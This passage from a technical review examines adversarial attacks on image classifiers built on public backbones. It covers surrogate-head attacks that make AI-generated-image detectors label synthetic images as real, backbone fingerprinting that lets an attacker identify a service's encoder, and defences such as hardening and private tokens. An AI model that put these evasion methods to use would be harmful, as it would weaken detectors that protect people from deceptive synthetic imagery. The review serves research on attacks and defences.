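How the operator had fine-tuned the target also made a large difference. Surrogate attacks came close to white-box success when the operator had trained only the head, but did much worse when the operator had trained all the weights. In that case, it hardly mattered what else the attacker knew.

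This makes knowledge of the mode less valuable than its top ranking suggests. If the surrogate's recipe matters little against fully fine-tuned targets, an attacker who doesn't know the mode can assume that the operator froze the backbone, since the attack benefits from a correct guess and loses little effectiveness from a wrong one.

An analysis of the target models' certainty supports the same conclusion. Arakelyan and colleagues measured the entropy of the output probabilities, which is low when a model puts nearly all its confidence in one answer. They then tested whether average entropy differed between groups of models, using the F-statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation within them.

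| Grouping | F on original images | F on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Target's mode | 0.00 | 1238.7 |
| Surrogate's mode | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Target's data set | 2812.25 | 1184.1 |
| Surrogate's data set | 8.31 | 5.0 |

Fully fine-tuned and head-only targets had equal output entropy on ordinary images but very different entropy on attacked ones. The surrogate's fine-tuning mode made no detectable difference. The target's data set has a large value in both columns, probably because the data sets have between 10 and 102 categories, so its value under attack is not evidence about the attack. Entropy is only an indirect measure of an attack's success, because a target's entropy can rise without its answer changing.

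The transfer rates count every image that the target mislabels after the attack, including those it had already mislabelled before. The paper gives an average rate for each backbone, and the table shows five of these averages, all for backbones that use ResNet-50 or a transformer of similar size.

| Backbone and pre-training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, restoring colours | 89.86% | 98.07% | 24.91% | 50.12% |
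| DeiT-Small, DINO | 63.37% | 85.08% | 26.56% | 47.26% |
| ResNet-50, detecting rotation | 47.71% | 72.61% | 37.86% | 45.69% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV (longer training) | 50.23% | 67.89% | 27.73% | 45.33% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 51.57% | 65.91% | 30.26% | 44.12% |

The targets built on the study's five colour-restoring backbones may never have learned the CIFAR tasks properly. Their rates are all close to the error rate of random guessing, which is 90% with ten categories and 99% with a hundred. The first row therefore may not show an especially vulnerable backbone. Each target's accuracy on unaltered images would show whether it had learned its task, but the paper doesn't list it.

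Transfer was weaker on Flowers and Pets than on the two CIFAR sets. Arakelyan and colleagues find this surprising, because these specialised data sets are less diverse than CIFAR-100. It isn't clear exactly what the attacker doesn't know about the data set. A surrogate trained on flowers has no category for a cat, and the paper doesn't explain which label its loss uses for a picture of one.

### Ten queries

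Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that the backbone attack clearly beats black-box attacks. Their black-box baseline was Square Attack, which uses random search. They describe it as a strong attack with a sizeable budget, but they allowed it only ten queries per image, to imitate real-world limits. In their review of earlier work, they report that such attacks usually need 1,000 to 100,000 queries per adversarial example.

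Ten queries are too few for a random search to make much progress. With the larger query budget in Chistyakova and Pautov's experiments, Square Attack fooled a ResNet-50 on nearly every image, though with a large perturbation limit. The ten-query comparison shows that knowing the backbone helps an attacker more than a handful of queries does, but not how the backbone attack compares with a query attack allowed many more queries.

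An attacker might be able to combine the backbone attack with a query search. The backbone attack needs no queries, and its failed examples could serve as starting points for the search, as the surrogates' failed examples did in Suya and colleagues' hybrid attack. Arakelyan and colleagues did not try this.

### Weights or recipe

Arakelyan and colleagues also claim that knowing the backbone's weights helps an attacker as much as knowing everything about the target except its weights. To test this, they trained two groups of models, one as targets and one as surrogates, from the same ResNet-50 backbone, pre-trained with a method called SwAV. The groups had the same data sets, modes and depths but different batch sizes (the number of images per training step), so their weights differed. On average, the backbone attack did at least as well as attacks using the matching surrogates, with only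 marginal differences on Flowers and Pets.

One backbone is weak evidence for a general rule, especially when average transfer varied so much among the 21 backbones. The comparison is also problematic because the attacker who supposedly lacks the target's weights trains surrogates from the same public backbone, and so has that backbone's weights. If the operator trained only the head, the surrogate and target have identical backbones.

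The experiment therefore compares two ways of attacking with a known backbone, one through the features and one through a well-matched head. It shows that an attacker who has the backbone gains little from also knowing the fine-tuning recipe. Measuring how much the weights themselves help would have required giving the second attacker a ResNet-50 pre-trained separately by the same method.

### Retraining the backbone as a defence

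If the attack depends on shared features, the operator can try to change them. The survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) recommends making the feature extractor considerably different from the public one as the most effective protection.

Retraining the backbone for protection reduces accuracy on some tasks but not others. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning was the most accurate method for flowers, at 95.59% compared with 43.63% when they trained only the last layer. For faces, full fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 98.55% to 75.85%. With 50 training images per person instead of 90, unfreezing just two more layers lowered accuracy to 19.1%, while the student with a frozen backbone reached 97.69%. Operators with little data benefit most from a public backbone and are least able to retrain it without losing accuracy.

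Ordinary fine-tuning may leave the student's weights too close to the teacher's, so Wang and colleagues also retrained the student on its own task with the added condition that its features differ from the teacher's by a set minimum. For faces, the success of targeted attacks fell from 92.6% to 30.87%, while accuracy fell only to 95.69%. For irises, targeted success fell to 12.6% and accuracy rose from 88.27% to 91.0%. The face model took two hours to retrain instead of a few minutes.

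Untargeted attacks still succeeded on 91.45% of faces and 94.83% of irises. The defence makes it harder to pass as a particular person but does little against someone who only wants to avoid recognition. Wang and colleagues saw no clear way around the defence, because the attacker lacks the student's training data and can't repeat the retraining. But attackers who distil a surrogate from the target's answers don't need that data, and the 2018 experiments did not include such attackers.

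More recent attacks are designed to survive fine-tuning. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) assumes an attacker who has the public encoder but no access to the tasks built on it, and requires the adversarial examples to work after fine-tuning. It also counts an attack as a failure unless the target gives the label the attacker predicted. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes attacks on public encoders as effective even after an operator has tuned the model on local data. That fits the ants and bees results better than the flowers results. An operator who relies on full fine-tuning for protection would have to check how far the features have moved.

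### Hardening the backbone

Adversarial training makes the features themselves less sensitive. If it makes a target robust to white-box attacks at a given budget, the target is also robust to gray-box attacks at that budget, because a white-box attacker can run any attack that a gray-box attacker can. This does not hold for a model that only seems robust because its gradients are misleading.

Operators can apply adversarial training while they fine-tune an ordinary public backbone, but the result is often poor. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) found that even small perturbations can reduce performance well below that of standard fine-tuning, in some cases nearly to random guessing. The model starts learning its new task much later than usual. As a remedy, the paper varies the perturbation size on a schedule during training.

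Another remedy is to train in two stages, first only the head and then all the weights, with adversarial examples in both. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), this raised robustness on a dog photo dataset by an average of 23.64% at a perturbation limit of 4 pixel levels and 11.70% at a limit of 8. Using PGD instead of the single-step attack in both stages took 4.2 times as long and added only 0.08% and 1.22%, respectively.

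Operators can also start from a backbone that someone else has hardened. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranks combinations of backbone and training method for operators who adversarially train only a linear head. Adversarially trained backbones took the first eight places. Using a hardened backbone suits operators with little data, because they don't have to retrain it.

Hardening usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier defence, Gen-AF, which raised accuracy on attacked images from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered it on clean images from 81.99% to 68.69%. Their defence, ZePAD, tries to avoid this loss by combining two public encoders that the operator hardens with a third that the operator trains on clean local data. The system weights their outputs by confidence, on the theory that the locally trained encoder will be more confident about clean images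 and the hardened ones about attacked images.

The claim of "zero sacrifice" holds better on average than for individual encoders. When encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 were also used to classify CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy rose from 93.34% to 93.57%, but it fell by 3.83 points for one of the eleven encoders. The large gains came on unfamiliar tasks. On house numbers, average accuracy rose from 66.41% to 94.59%, probably because the third encoder had learned from digits and the original backbone had not. An attacker who guessed both public encoders could attack them together, as other attackers do with ensembles of surrogates.

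The drawback of a public hardened backbone is that the attacker can also download it and use it as a surrogate. Djilani and colleagues found that a hardened surrogate helps against hardened targets, and it may also help against ordinary ones, as Awad and colleagues concluded. Attacks on the strongest targets still mostly failed. Arakelyan and colleagues reported high success rates, but the 21 backbones they tested all came from ordinary self-supervised training, so those rates may not hold for targets built on a hardened backbone.

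## A surrogate head against detectors of synthetic images

Many detectors of AI-generated images consist of a public backbone with a small trained head. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked three such detectors, knowing the backbone but not the head's weights. Attacking the backbone's features alone, as Arakelyan and colleagues had done, succeeded about half the time at best. Adding a surrogate head trained to tell real from synthetic images raised the success rate to almost 100% on two of the three detectors.

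### Why detectors freeze a public backbone

Early detectors were convolutional networks trained to detect fine traces left by particular image generators, and they often failed on images from other generators. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023) instead froze the image encoder of CLIP, a public model trained to match images with their captions, and trained only a single linear layer of a few hundred weights on its features. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) found that a handful of images was enough to train a good detector on CLIP's features, even if none came from the generator under test.

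Retraining the backbone can make a detector much less accurate. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, trained a linear head on Perception Encoder, a newer image-and-text model, using synthetic images from only one generator. The detector was 95.9% accurate on Chameleon, a test set of highly realistic synthetic images and real photographs. When they also adjusted the backbone with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights, accuracy fell to 63.5%. They believe the backbone had learned to recognise synthetic images because its pre-training data contained many of them, and that fitting it to one generator overwrote this ability. Operators therefore have a good reason to use the public backbone unchanged.

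Keeping the head secret may not protect the detector much either. *SSAFE* (2026) points out that training a linear layer on fixed features is a convex problem with no false minima, so two people who train a linear head on the same data should end up with nearly the same one. Cai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, start from a head that anyone can compute. They run the phrases "AI generated" and "a real photo" through the backbone's text encoder and use the resulting vectors as the head's initial weights. With one backbone, MoEViE, this head averaged 91.6% accuracy on nine test sets before any training and 98.5% after it. An attacker who guessed this design could build most of the detector from the downloaded backbone.

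### Training the surrogate head

Musso and colleagues call their method the Surrogate Iterative Adversarial Attack (SIAA). In its first phase, the attacker trains a head with two branches on labelled real and synthetic images. One branch passes the backbone's features through a linear layer, sets negative values to zero and produces a vector $v'$ for each image. The other passes CLIP's text embeddings of "The image is real" and "The image is fake" through its own linear layer, producing the vectors $t'_0$ (real) and $t'_1$ (fake), which serve as anchors for the two classes. Training updates only the two linear layers, while the backbone and text encoder stay frozen.

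For an image with the correct label $y$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta(e)\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{pull}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{push}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

with the three terms

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pull}} = \|v' - t'_y\|_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{push}} = \big[\max(0,\ m - \|v' - t'_{1-y}\|_2)\big]^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = \max(0,\ 2m - \|t'_y - t'_{1-y}\|_2)$$

The pull term draws each image towards the anchor for its own class. The push term penalises an image only if it lies within a distance $m$ of the wrong anchor. The text term keeps the anchors at least $2m$ apart, so that clusters of radius $m$ around them cannot overlap. The weight $\beta(e)$ grows to 1 over the first 10 of the 20 training rounds, so the head mainly separates the anchors early in training and then arranges the images around them.

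Musso and colleagues set $m$ to 1 and scale all the vectors to length 1 before computing the loss. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the text term reaches zero only when the anchors point in exactly opposite directions. When they do, the cosine between $v'$ and one anchor determines an image's distance to both, so the surrogate works much like an ordinary two-layer classifier with one real-or-fake score.

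It is unclear whether the text encoder contributes to the attack's success, which Musso and colleagues credit to combining text and image features. The encoder supplies the same two vectors for every image, and the text branch can move them almost anywhere, so two anchors learned from scratch might work just as well. The experiments don't include that comparison. In the detectors of Cai and colleagues, the wording carries information because the image and text encoders were trained together, but two of the three backbones that Musso and colleagues attacked were not trained with the text encoder.

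### Attacking through the learned space

In the second phase, the attacker runs PGD on the image to increase

$$\mathcal{J} = \|v' - t'_y\|_2 - \|v' - t'_{1-y}\|_2$$

$\mathcal{J}$ is the distance to the correct anchor minus the distance to the wrong one. If a synthetic image starts 0.8 from the "fake" anchor and 1.8 from the "real" one, $\mathcal{J} = -1$. PGD increases $\mathcal{J}$, which reaches 0 when the image is equally far from both anchors, and any further increase puts the image on the "real" side. The attacker starts from a random point within the usual budget of 8/255 and takes 14 steps. The attack sends no queries to the target, and it can only succeed if the target's head separates real from synthetic images in a similar way.

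Musso and colleagues tested the attack on detectors built on CLIP, on Swin (a transformer for images) and on DINOv2 (a transformer trained on images without captions or labels). Each detector had a two-layer head. The attacker and the operator trained on the same 10,000 real photographs and 10,000 synthetic images, with the same augmentation, including rotation, blur and compression. The test set contained 9,000 images from nine generators and 1,000 photographs, so the results mostly concern synthetic images passed off as real.

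The table compares SIAA with three other attacks. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen synthetic image a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one. It is 1 for a perfect detector, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for one that always scores the real image higher.

| Attack | CLIP: success | CLIP: AUC | Swin: success | Swin: AUC | DINOv2: success | DINOv2: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
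| None | – | 0.88 | – | 0.79 | – | 0.83 |
| Backbone features alone | 50% | 0.54 | 51% | 0.47 | 28% | 0.63 |
| With an added linear layer | 83% | 0.23 | 84% | 0.21 | 49% | 0.50 |
| SIAA | 100% | 0.00 | 99% | 0.00 | 56% | 0.49 |
| White-box PGD | 100% | 0.00 | 100% | 0.00 | 62% | 0.32 |

On CLIP and Swin, the features-only attack performed at about chance level. A detector has only two categories, so a change to the features in an arbitrary direction can easily leave the label unchanged. In the experiments of Arakelyan and colleagues, which used 10 to 102 categories, almost any large change in the features leads to a wrong category.

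The added linear layer accounts for two thirds to three quarters of SIAA's improvement over the features-only attack. Most of a backbone's features describe what a picture shows, and a detector's head can ignore them. Musso and colleagues plotted CLIP's features before and after the first trained layer of a detector, and attribute the features' grouping by label to that layer. An attacker who trains a similar layer wastes less of the perturbation budget on features the detector doesn't use. SIAA also moves the features toward the anchor of the opposite class, which probably explains much of the remaining gain.

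Arakelyan and colleagues had found that attacking the features alone usually worked better than attacking through a surrogate's head. The results don't necessarily conflict, since many of their surrogates had learned a different set of categories from the target, whereas Musso and colleagues' attacker knows that the task is to separate real from synthetic images.

### The cost of each missing fact

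Musso and colleagues then took away some of the attacker's other knowledge, using the CLIP detector as the target.

| Attacker's situation | Success | AUC after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same data and augmentation, two-layer target head | 100% | 0.00 |
| Target head has one layer | 98.1% | 0.05 |
| Target head has three layers | 99.0% | 0.03 |
| Augmentation unknown | 98.5% | 0.02 |
| Only 100 real and 100 synthetic training images | 98.5% | 0.02 |
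| Only 100 of each, augmentation unknown | 96.0% | 0.01 |
| Different training data | 85.0% | 0.07 |
| Different training data, augmentation unknown | 70.0% | 0.28 |

The depth of the target's head hardly mattered, so an operator gains little by adding a layer or two. The amount of data hardly mattered either. Cutting the attacker's training set from 20,000 images to 200 weakened the attack by 1.5 percentage points, while replacing it with 20,000 images from other sources weakened it by 15. However, the 200 images came from the target's own training set, which an outsider may not have.

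The replacement set contained synthetic images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a later generator than the one used for the target's training set. Its real photographs came from two other collections, one of them made up of faces. A surrogate trained on this set may learn differences between the synthetic and real images that the target's head doesn't use.

An attacker who didn't know the target's augmentation lost 1.5 points with the right images and another 15 with the wrong ones. Augmentation discourages a model from relying on peculiarities of its training images, and that reliance does more harm if the target never saw those images. In these tests, an attacker who didn't know the augmentation used none. Blur, compression and cropping are standard choices, so a real attacker could try them and would probably do better than 70%.

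Attackers may also be able to guess the training data. Zhou et al. and Cai et al. trained their detectors on the same public set of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. An operator who trains on a private collection withholds this information, which is the most valuable to an attacker of the facts in the table.

### Attacks on other backbones

Choosing the wrong backbone reduced attack success far more than any of these gaps. Attacks computed on CLIP fooled the Swin detector about 56% of the time, and attacks computed on Swin fooled the CLIP detector at a similar rate. Attacks computed on either of these backbones fooled the DINOv2 detector only 8 to 10% of the time. Attacks computed on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detector on 31% of images and the Swin detector on 28%.

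Musso and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer between CLIP and Swin because the two had similar pre-training objectives. Yet elsewhere they contrast CLIP's training on captions with Swin's supervised training. Gradient alignment would be a more direct test of their explanation, but they don't report it.

Earlier experiments also showed that the type of backbone affects how well attacks transfer. De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, attacked four convolutional detectors and four based on CLIP-type models. White-box PGD always succeeded. At the lower of two perturbation strengths, attacks computed on one family fooled the other on less than 46% of images. The perturbations for CLIP-type detectors consisted mostly of coarser patterns than those for convolutional ones, which suggests that the two families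 rely on different image details.

An attacker who doesn't know the backbone can attack several surrogates together. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, computed perturbations on seven detectors at once, which reduced the accuracy of every other detector they tested. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, combined several surrogates with random resizing at each step and reduced the average AUC of four detectors from 0.875 to about 0. They call this a black-box attack, but all four detectors had learned from the same training set and two used CLIP, so the surrogates had much in common with the targets. The AUC of the commercial detector HIVE, about which the attackers knew nothing, fell less, from 0.989 to 0.766.

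### Is DINOv2 really more robust?

Even white-box PGD fooled the DINOv2 detector on only 62% of images. Musso and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested. DINOv2 learned from whole images and from small patches, which may make its features more stable. It also uses register tokens, extra inputs that absorb unusually large values inside the network. They think both make the loss smoother, leaving fewer sharp gradients for PGD to follow.

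Other experiments make this explanation doubtful. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, attacked eight DINOv2 models with linear heads trained on ImageNet. White-box PGD with the same budget of 8/255 and 30 steps reduced their accuracy from 79.8–86.3% to below 1%. The four models with register tokens did no better than the four without. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022) had also found no significant difference in white-box robustness between supervised transformers and those trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2.

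ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so its labels are easier to change than a real-or-fake label, and DINOv2 may still be more robust as a detector. The attack may also have been too weak. SIAA and white-box PGD used different heads and both did poorly, which suggests the cause is something they shared, either the backbone or the attack settings. Running white-box PGD for more steps, from several starting points and with a different loss, would help distinguish these two explanations.

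The transfer results are inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found that smoother surrogates produce attacks that transfer better, other things being equal, yet attacks from DINOv2 transferred less well than attacks transferred between CLIP and Swin. The reason may be that DINOv2's gradients are less like those of the other two models.

### Weak targets and possible defences

Musso and colleagues count successes only among images that the detector first classified correctly, so a rate of 100% does not mean that the attack caused every error. The detectors were also mediocre, with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.88 on unaltered images. A weak detector may classify many images correctly by only a narrow margin, which makes those classifications easy to change. Mavali and colleagues omit success rates because a high rate can reflect either a strong attack or a weak detector. The AUC of 0.00 on CLIP and Swin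 is better evidence of a strong attack, since an attack that changed only borderline classifications would not have reversed the whole ranking.

The attack still needs testing on better detectors, such as those built on Perception Encoder. All the targets had frozen backbones and heads of at most three layers. Musso and colleagues leave detectors with fully fine-tuned backbones to future work. Fine-tuning might weaken the attack, but the LoRA results suggest that it could ruin a detector's accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators.

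Another option is to replace the backbone with a hardened one. When Mavali and colleagues did this with CLIP, the AUC under their strongest attack rose from 0 to 0.757. However, an attacker could use the same hardened backbone as a surrogate.

Operators can also keep a small part of the backbone's input secret. Pulfer and colleagues added ten private tokens to the sequence of image patches that DINOv2 processes. They trained only these tokens, to keep the features of attacked images close to those of the originals. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from less than 1% to between 30.5% and 69.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by an average of 0.5 points. Pulfer and colleagues call the attacks white-box, but their attacker computes the perturbation without knowing about the tokens. An attacker who knew of the defence could train substitute tokens on the public backbone, much as SIAA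 trains a substitute head.

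## Finding out which backbone a service uses

The attacks in the last two sections require knowing the target's backbone. Many operators don't publish it, but an attacker can often identify it by sending the service a few hundred images and comparing the labels it returns.

### Predicting a model's design from its answers

An early method trains one model to recognise the design of another. Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, trained 10,000 digit classifiers of different designs, discarded the inaccurate ones and combined some of the rest into ensembles. They sent the same 100 digits to 5,000 of these classifiers and trained a "metamodel" to predict 12 properties of a classifier from its answers. The properties included the number of layers, the training algorithm and which part of the data the classifier was trained on. The table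 gives the metamodel's average accuracy on 1,000 other classifiers.

| What the classifier returns | Images sent | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (guessing) | – | 34.9% |
| Most likely label | 100 digits | 39.5% |
| Least likely label | 100 digits | 54.4% |
| All ten labels in order | 100 digits | 69.7% |
| Probabilities | 100 digits | 73.4% |
| Probabilities | 100 images optimised for the purpose | 80.1% |

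Accurate classifiers mostly agree on the top label, so that label alone reveals little about their design. Oh and colleagues conclude that one label for each of 100 inputs reveals a great deal, but this holds only for the least likely label, which an ordinary service has no reason to return.

Optimised images can make the top label more informative. Oh and colleagues computed one image that classifiers tended to label "1" if they used max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, and "0" if they did not. That single query showed whether a classifier used max pooling with 94.8% accuracy.

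They then tried to identify the architecture family of ImageNet classifiers, using 19 public models from five families. The metamodel predicted the correct family in 90.4% of trials with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Knowing the family made transfer attacks slightly more effective. Adversarial examples computed on surrogates from the predicted family gave the targets an average error rate of 85.7%, compared with 82.2% for examples computed on one network from each family. Surrogates from the target's own family raised the error rate from 75% to 87% for ResNets, but lowered it from 70% to 64% for SqueezeNets. These rates come from only 100 photographs, and the networks misclassified 28 to 38% of those before they were altered.

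An attacker who knows only the model's family does not have its weights. But if the operator built on a public backbone, the attacker can test a list of specific backbones whose weights are already available.

### Image pairs that match under one backbone

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, use pairs of images to test each candidate backbone from such a list. They take an ordinary photograph and compute a second image that has nearly the same features under one candidate. As in the 2018 attack by Wang and colleagues, a service built on that backbone should give both images the same label. Under a different backbone, the two images usually have different features and often get different labels. With 100 pairs for each of seven candidates, the method identified the backbone of all 126 classifiers that used one of these backbones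 unchanged.

*Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (PEI; Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents the same weakness as new and exploits it with less access. Chen and colleagues need the candidates' weights to compute gradients, whereas a PEI attacker only needs to submit images to each candidate encoder and receive the features.

Let $f_i$ be the $i$-th candidate and $x$ a reference photograph. The attacker starts with random noise and changes it step by step into a probe $x'$ that minimises the matching loss

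$$\mathcal{L}_i(x') = \|f_i(x') - f_i(x)\|_2^2$$

The result still looks nothing like the photograph. The attacker makes several probes for each of several photographs, sends them all to the service $g$, and gives the candidate a score $\zeta_i$, the share of its probes that receive the same label as their reference photograph:

$$\zeta_i = \frac{\text{number of probes with } g(x') = g(x)}{M_1 M_2}$$

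Here $M_1$ is the number of photographs and $M_2$ the number of probes for each. The attacker then measures how far each score stands out from the rest:

$$z_i = \frac{\zeta_i - \bar{\zeta}}{s}$$

where $\bar{\zeta}$ is the mean of all the candidates' scores and $s$ their sample standard deviation. If exactly one candidate has a $z$ above 1.7, the attacker concludes that the service uses it. Otherwise the method gives no answer.

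For one of the services in the study, the six scores were 46%, 22%, 10%, 2%, 2% and 0%. Their mean is 13.7% and their standard deviation is 17.8%, so the leading candidate has a $z$ of 1.81, compared with 0.47 for the next. The method correctly identifies the leading candidate as the backbone.

### The cost of an attack

Fu and colleagues used 10 reference photographs and 5 probes for each, so 50 probes per candidate. They optimised each probe for 100 steps. At every step they estimated the gradient along 100 random directions, querying the candidate on both sides of the current image. The total for one candidate is

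$$10 \times 5 \times 100 \times 2 \times 100 = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ queries}$$

Companies that sell access to image encoders charged at most \$0.0001 per image in May 2025, or about \$100 per candidate. An attacker who can download the encoder avoids this cost. All six encoders in the main experiment were on Hugging Face, a public model repository. With the weights, the same 50 probes take 5,000 ordinary gradient computations.

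The target receives far fewer queries. With six candidates, the attacker sends it 300 probes and the 10 photographs, 310 images in all. The probes don't depend on the target, so the attacker can reuse them on every other service.

### Results on eighteen services

Fu and colleagues trained a small head on each of six frozen encoders for each of three tasks, which gave 18 classifiers. The tasks were CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and Food-101 (photographs of 101 dishes). Two encoders came in both Hugging Face (HF) and Microsoft (MS) versions. Each cell of the table gives the score of the encoder the service used, followed by the highest score among the other five.

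| Encoder in the service | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 (HF) | 52%, 2% | 58%, 16% | 32%, 0% |
| ResNet-50 (HF) | 50%, 16% | 46%, 30% | 16%, 8% |
| ResNet-34 (MS) | 54%, 42% | 36%, 24% | 6%, 0% |
| ResNet-50 (MS) | 46%, 22% | 30%, 24% (no answer) | 4%, 0% |
| MobileNetV3 | 36%, 0% | 6%, 24% (no answer) | 20%, 0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 50%, 20% | 16%, 10% | 2%, 0% |

PEI identified the encoder of 16 services and was inconclusive for the other two. When Fu and colleagues retrained the heads five times from different starting weights, the method never misidentified an encoder, and for 16 of the 18 combinations it gave the same result at least 80% of the time. On two CIFAR-10 services, varying the head from one to four layers made little difference.

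Both failures were on house numbers. The reference images were photographs of everyday objects, which a digit classifier must label as one of ten digits. Chen and colleagues also got clearer evidence from digit classifiers when they used images of digits than when they used everyday photographs. An attacker who knows the service's task could therefore choose more suitable reference images.

Some wrong candidates scored as high as 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute such false matches to the service giving the same label to many images it can't recognise. The scores for CLIP on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. All five wrong candidates scored exactly 20%, as they would if all their probes got the same label and two of the ten photographs also had that label.

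### The limits of the z-score

The $z$-score has a maximum that depends only on the number of candidates $n$. It is highest when one candidate scores $a$ and all the others score the same, for instance 0. The mean is then $a/n$ and the standard deviation $a/\sqrt{n}$, so

$$z_{\max} = \frac{a - a/n}{a/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This gives 2.04 for six candidates, 1.79 for five and 1.5 for four. With four candidates, the rule can never identify an encoder, even if every probe for the right one matches and every other probe fails. An attacker who has narrowed the list to a few likely backbones would need a different rule.

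Because $a$ cancels out, the maximum also doesn't reflect the amount of evidence. On Food-101, CLIP reached 2.04 with a single match in 50 probes, the same value that ResNet-34 (HF) reached with 16 matches. Across the six Food-101 services, probes for wrong candidates matched 5 times in 1,500, so one match among the 300 probes sent to the CLIP service is about what chance would produce. However, all five false matches occurred on one service, which makes the false-match rate uncertain.

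Fu and colleagues chose a threshold of 1.7 because a normally distributed score exceeds it only 4.45% of the time, which they take as the false-positive rate. But that figure applies to a single score from a known distribution. The attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation from the six scores themselves, and any of the six can cross the threshold. If none of the six candidates were right and their scores were normally distributed, one would cross it about 12% of the time. With five candidates this falls to about 3%, because the threshold is so close to the maximum possible score. Real scores also aren't normally distributed, since many are tied at zero.

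Picking the candidate with the highest score would have identified 17 of the 18 encoders, one more than the rule did. The rule is useful only if it can detect when none of the candidates is right.

### When the right encoder is not on the list

To test this, Fu and colleagues removed the true encoder from the list for each CIFAR-10 service and ran the attack with the remaining five. In one of the six cases, the rule selected a wrong encoder because of a single matching probe. They nevertheless claim in their introduction that the attack produces no false positives even when the true encoder is missing from the list. In two other cases, the five remaining scores were identical, so the standard deviation was zero and the $z$-scores were undefined.

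The published scores allow the same test on the other two tasks. On SVHN, the rule would have made no mistakes. On Food-101, it would have wrongly matched the service built on Hugging Face's ResNet-50 to Microsoft's version, with a $z$ of 1.73. In the other five cases, every remaining score was zero.

Chen and colleagues use a fixed minimum instead. Their method names a candidate backbone only if at least 30% of its pairs match, or 75% if the service has only two categories. It wrongly named a backbone for 5 of 18 classifiers (28%) built on a backbone missing from the list, and for 5 of 36 (14%) trained from scratch.

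They also propose a test that discounts false matches. The attacker removes the most frequent label from the matches and counts the rest. If the service's labels were unrelated to the features, each remaining match would have a probability of at most one half, so $K$ of them would have a probability of at most $(1/2)^K$. Seven matches bring this bound below 1%. When the right backbone was on the list, every answer that passed the test was correct. When the attacker used random noise instead of photographs as reference images, only 41 of 126 answers passed, but all 41 were correct.

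Three of PEI's successes on Food-101 had one, two and three matches respectively, too few to pass the test. The test rules out a classifier that assigns labels arbitrarily, but a service built on a similar backbone that isn't on the list could still produce seven genuine matches.

Fu and colleagues argue that a short list of candidate encoders is enough because most services use encoders from a few well-known suppliers. Whether this holds for models that combine images and text depends on the developer. According to *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), the LLaVA models use a CLIP encoder and Idefics3 uses SigLIP, both public, but the Qwen models use encoders trained specifically for them. A list of only stand-alone public encoders would not include the Qwen ones.

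### Backbones that the operator has changed

The services Fu and colleagues tested all used frozen encoders. Chen and colleagues also tested backbones in which the operator had retrained the last one to five blocks of layers, and their method generally became less accurate as more of the weights changed. The evidence weakened most for ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales features using running averages of their mean and variance. Fine-tuning updates those averages as well as the weights, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this shifts the features enough to spoil the match.

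Operators can also discard part of the backbone. The method still identified all 126 backbones when the last block was missing and the attacker didn't know it, but only 83 when two blocks were missing. The earlier layers respond to edges and textures, which different backbones represent in similar ways.

Fine-tuning that hides a backbone's identity probably also makes that identity less useful to an attacker, because attacks that exploit a known backbone rely on the same features as the probes that identify it. However, the probes and the attacks may stop working at different amounts of fine-tuning, and neither study measured both on the same fine-tuned services.

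Better probes might survive more retraining. In *UniReFP*, Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed probes for owners who want to recognise a stolen backbone after someone has attached a new head, fine-tuned the model and perhaps switched it from image classification to object detection. They alter groups of images so that the members of each group have similar features at several layers of the protected backbone but produce widely differing answers on independently trained classifiers. The owner checks whether the suspect model treats the members of each group alike. Geng and colleagues report that these fingerprints work better than earlier ones, including after a change of task.

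PEI's matching loss makes a probe match its photograph under one candidate, but it has no equivalent of that second condition, so the two may also match under other candidates. An attacker already has access to those candidates and could add a penalty for matching under them without sending the target more queries. Fu and colleagues did not try this.

### From the name to a better surrogate

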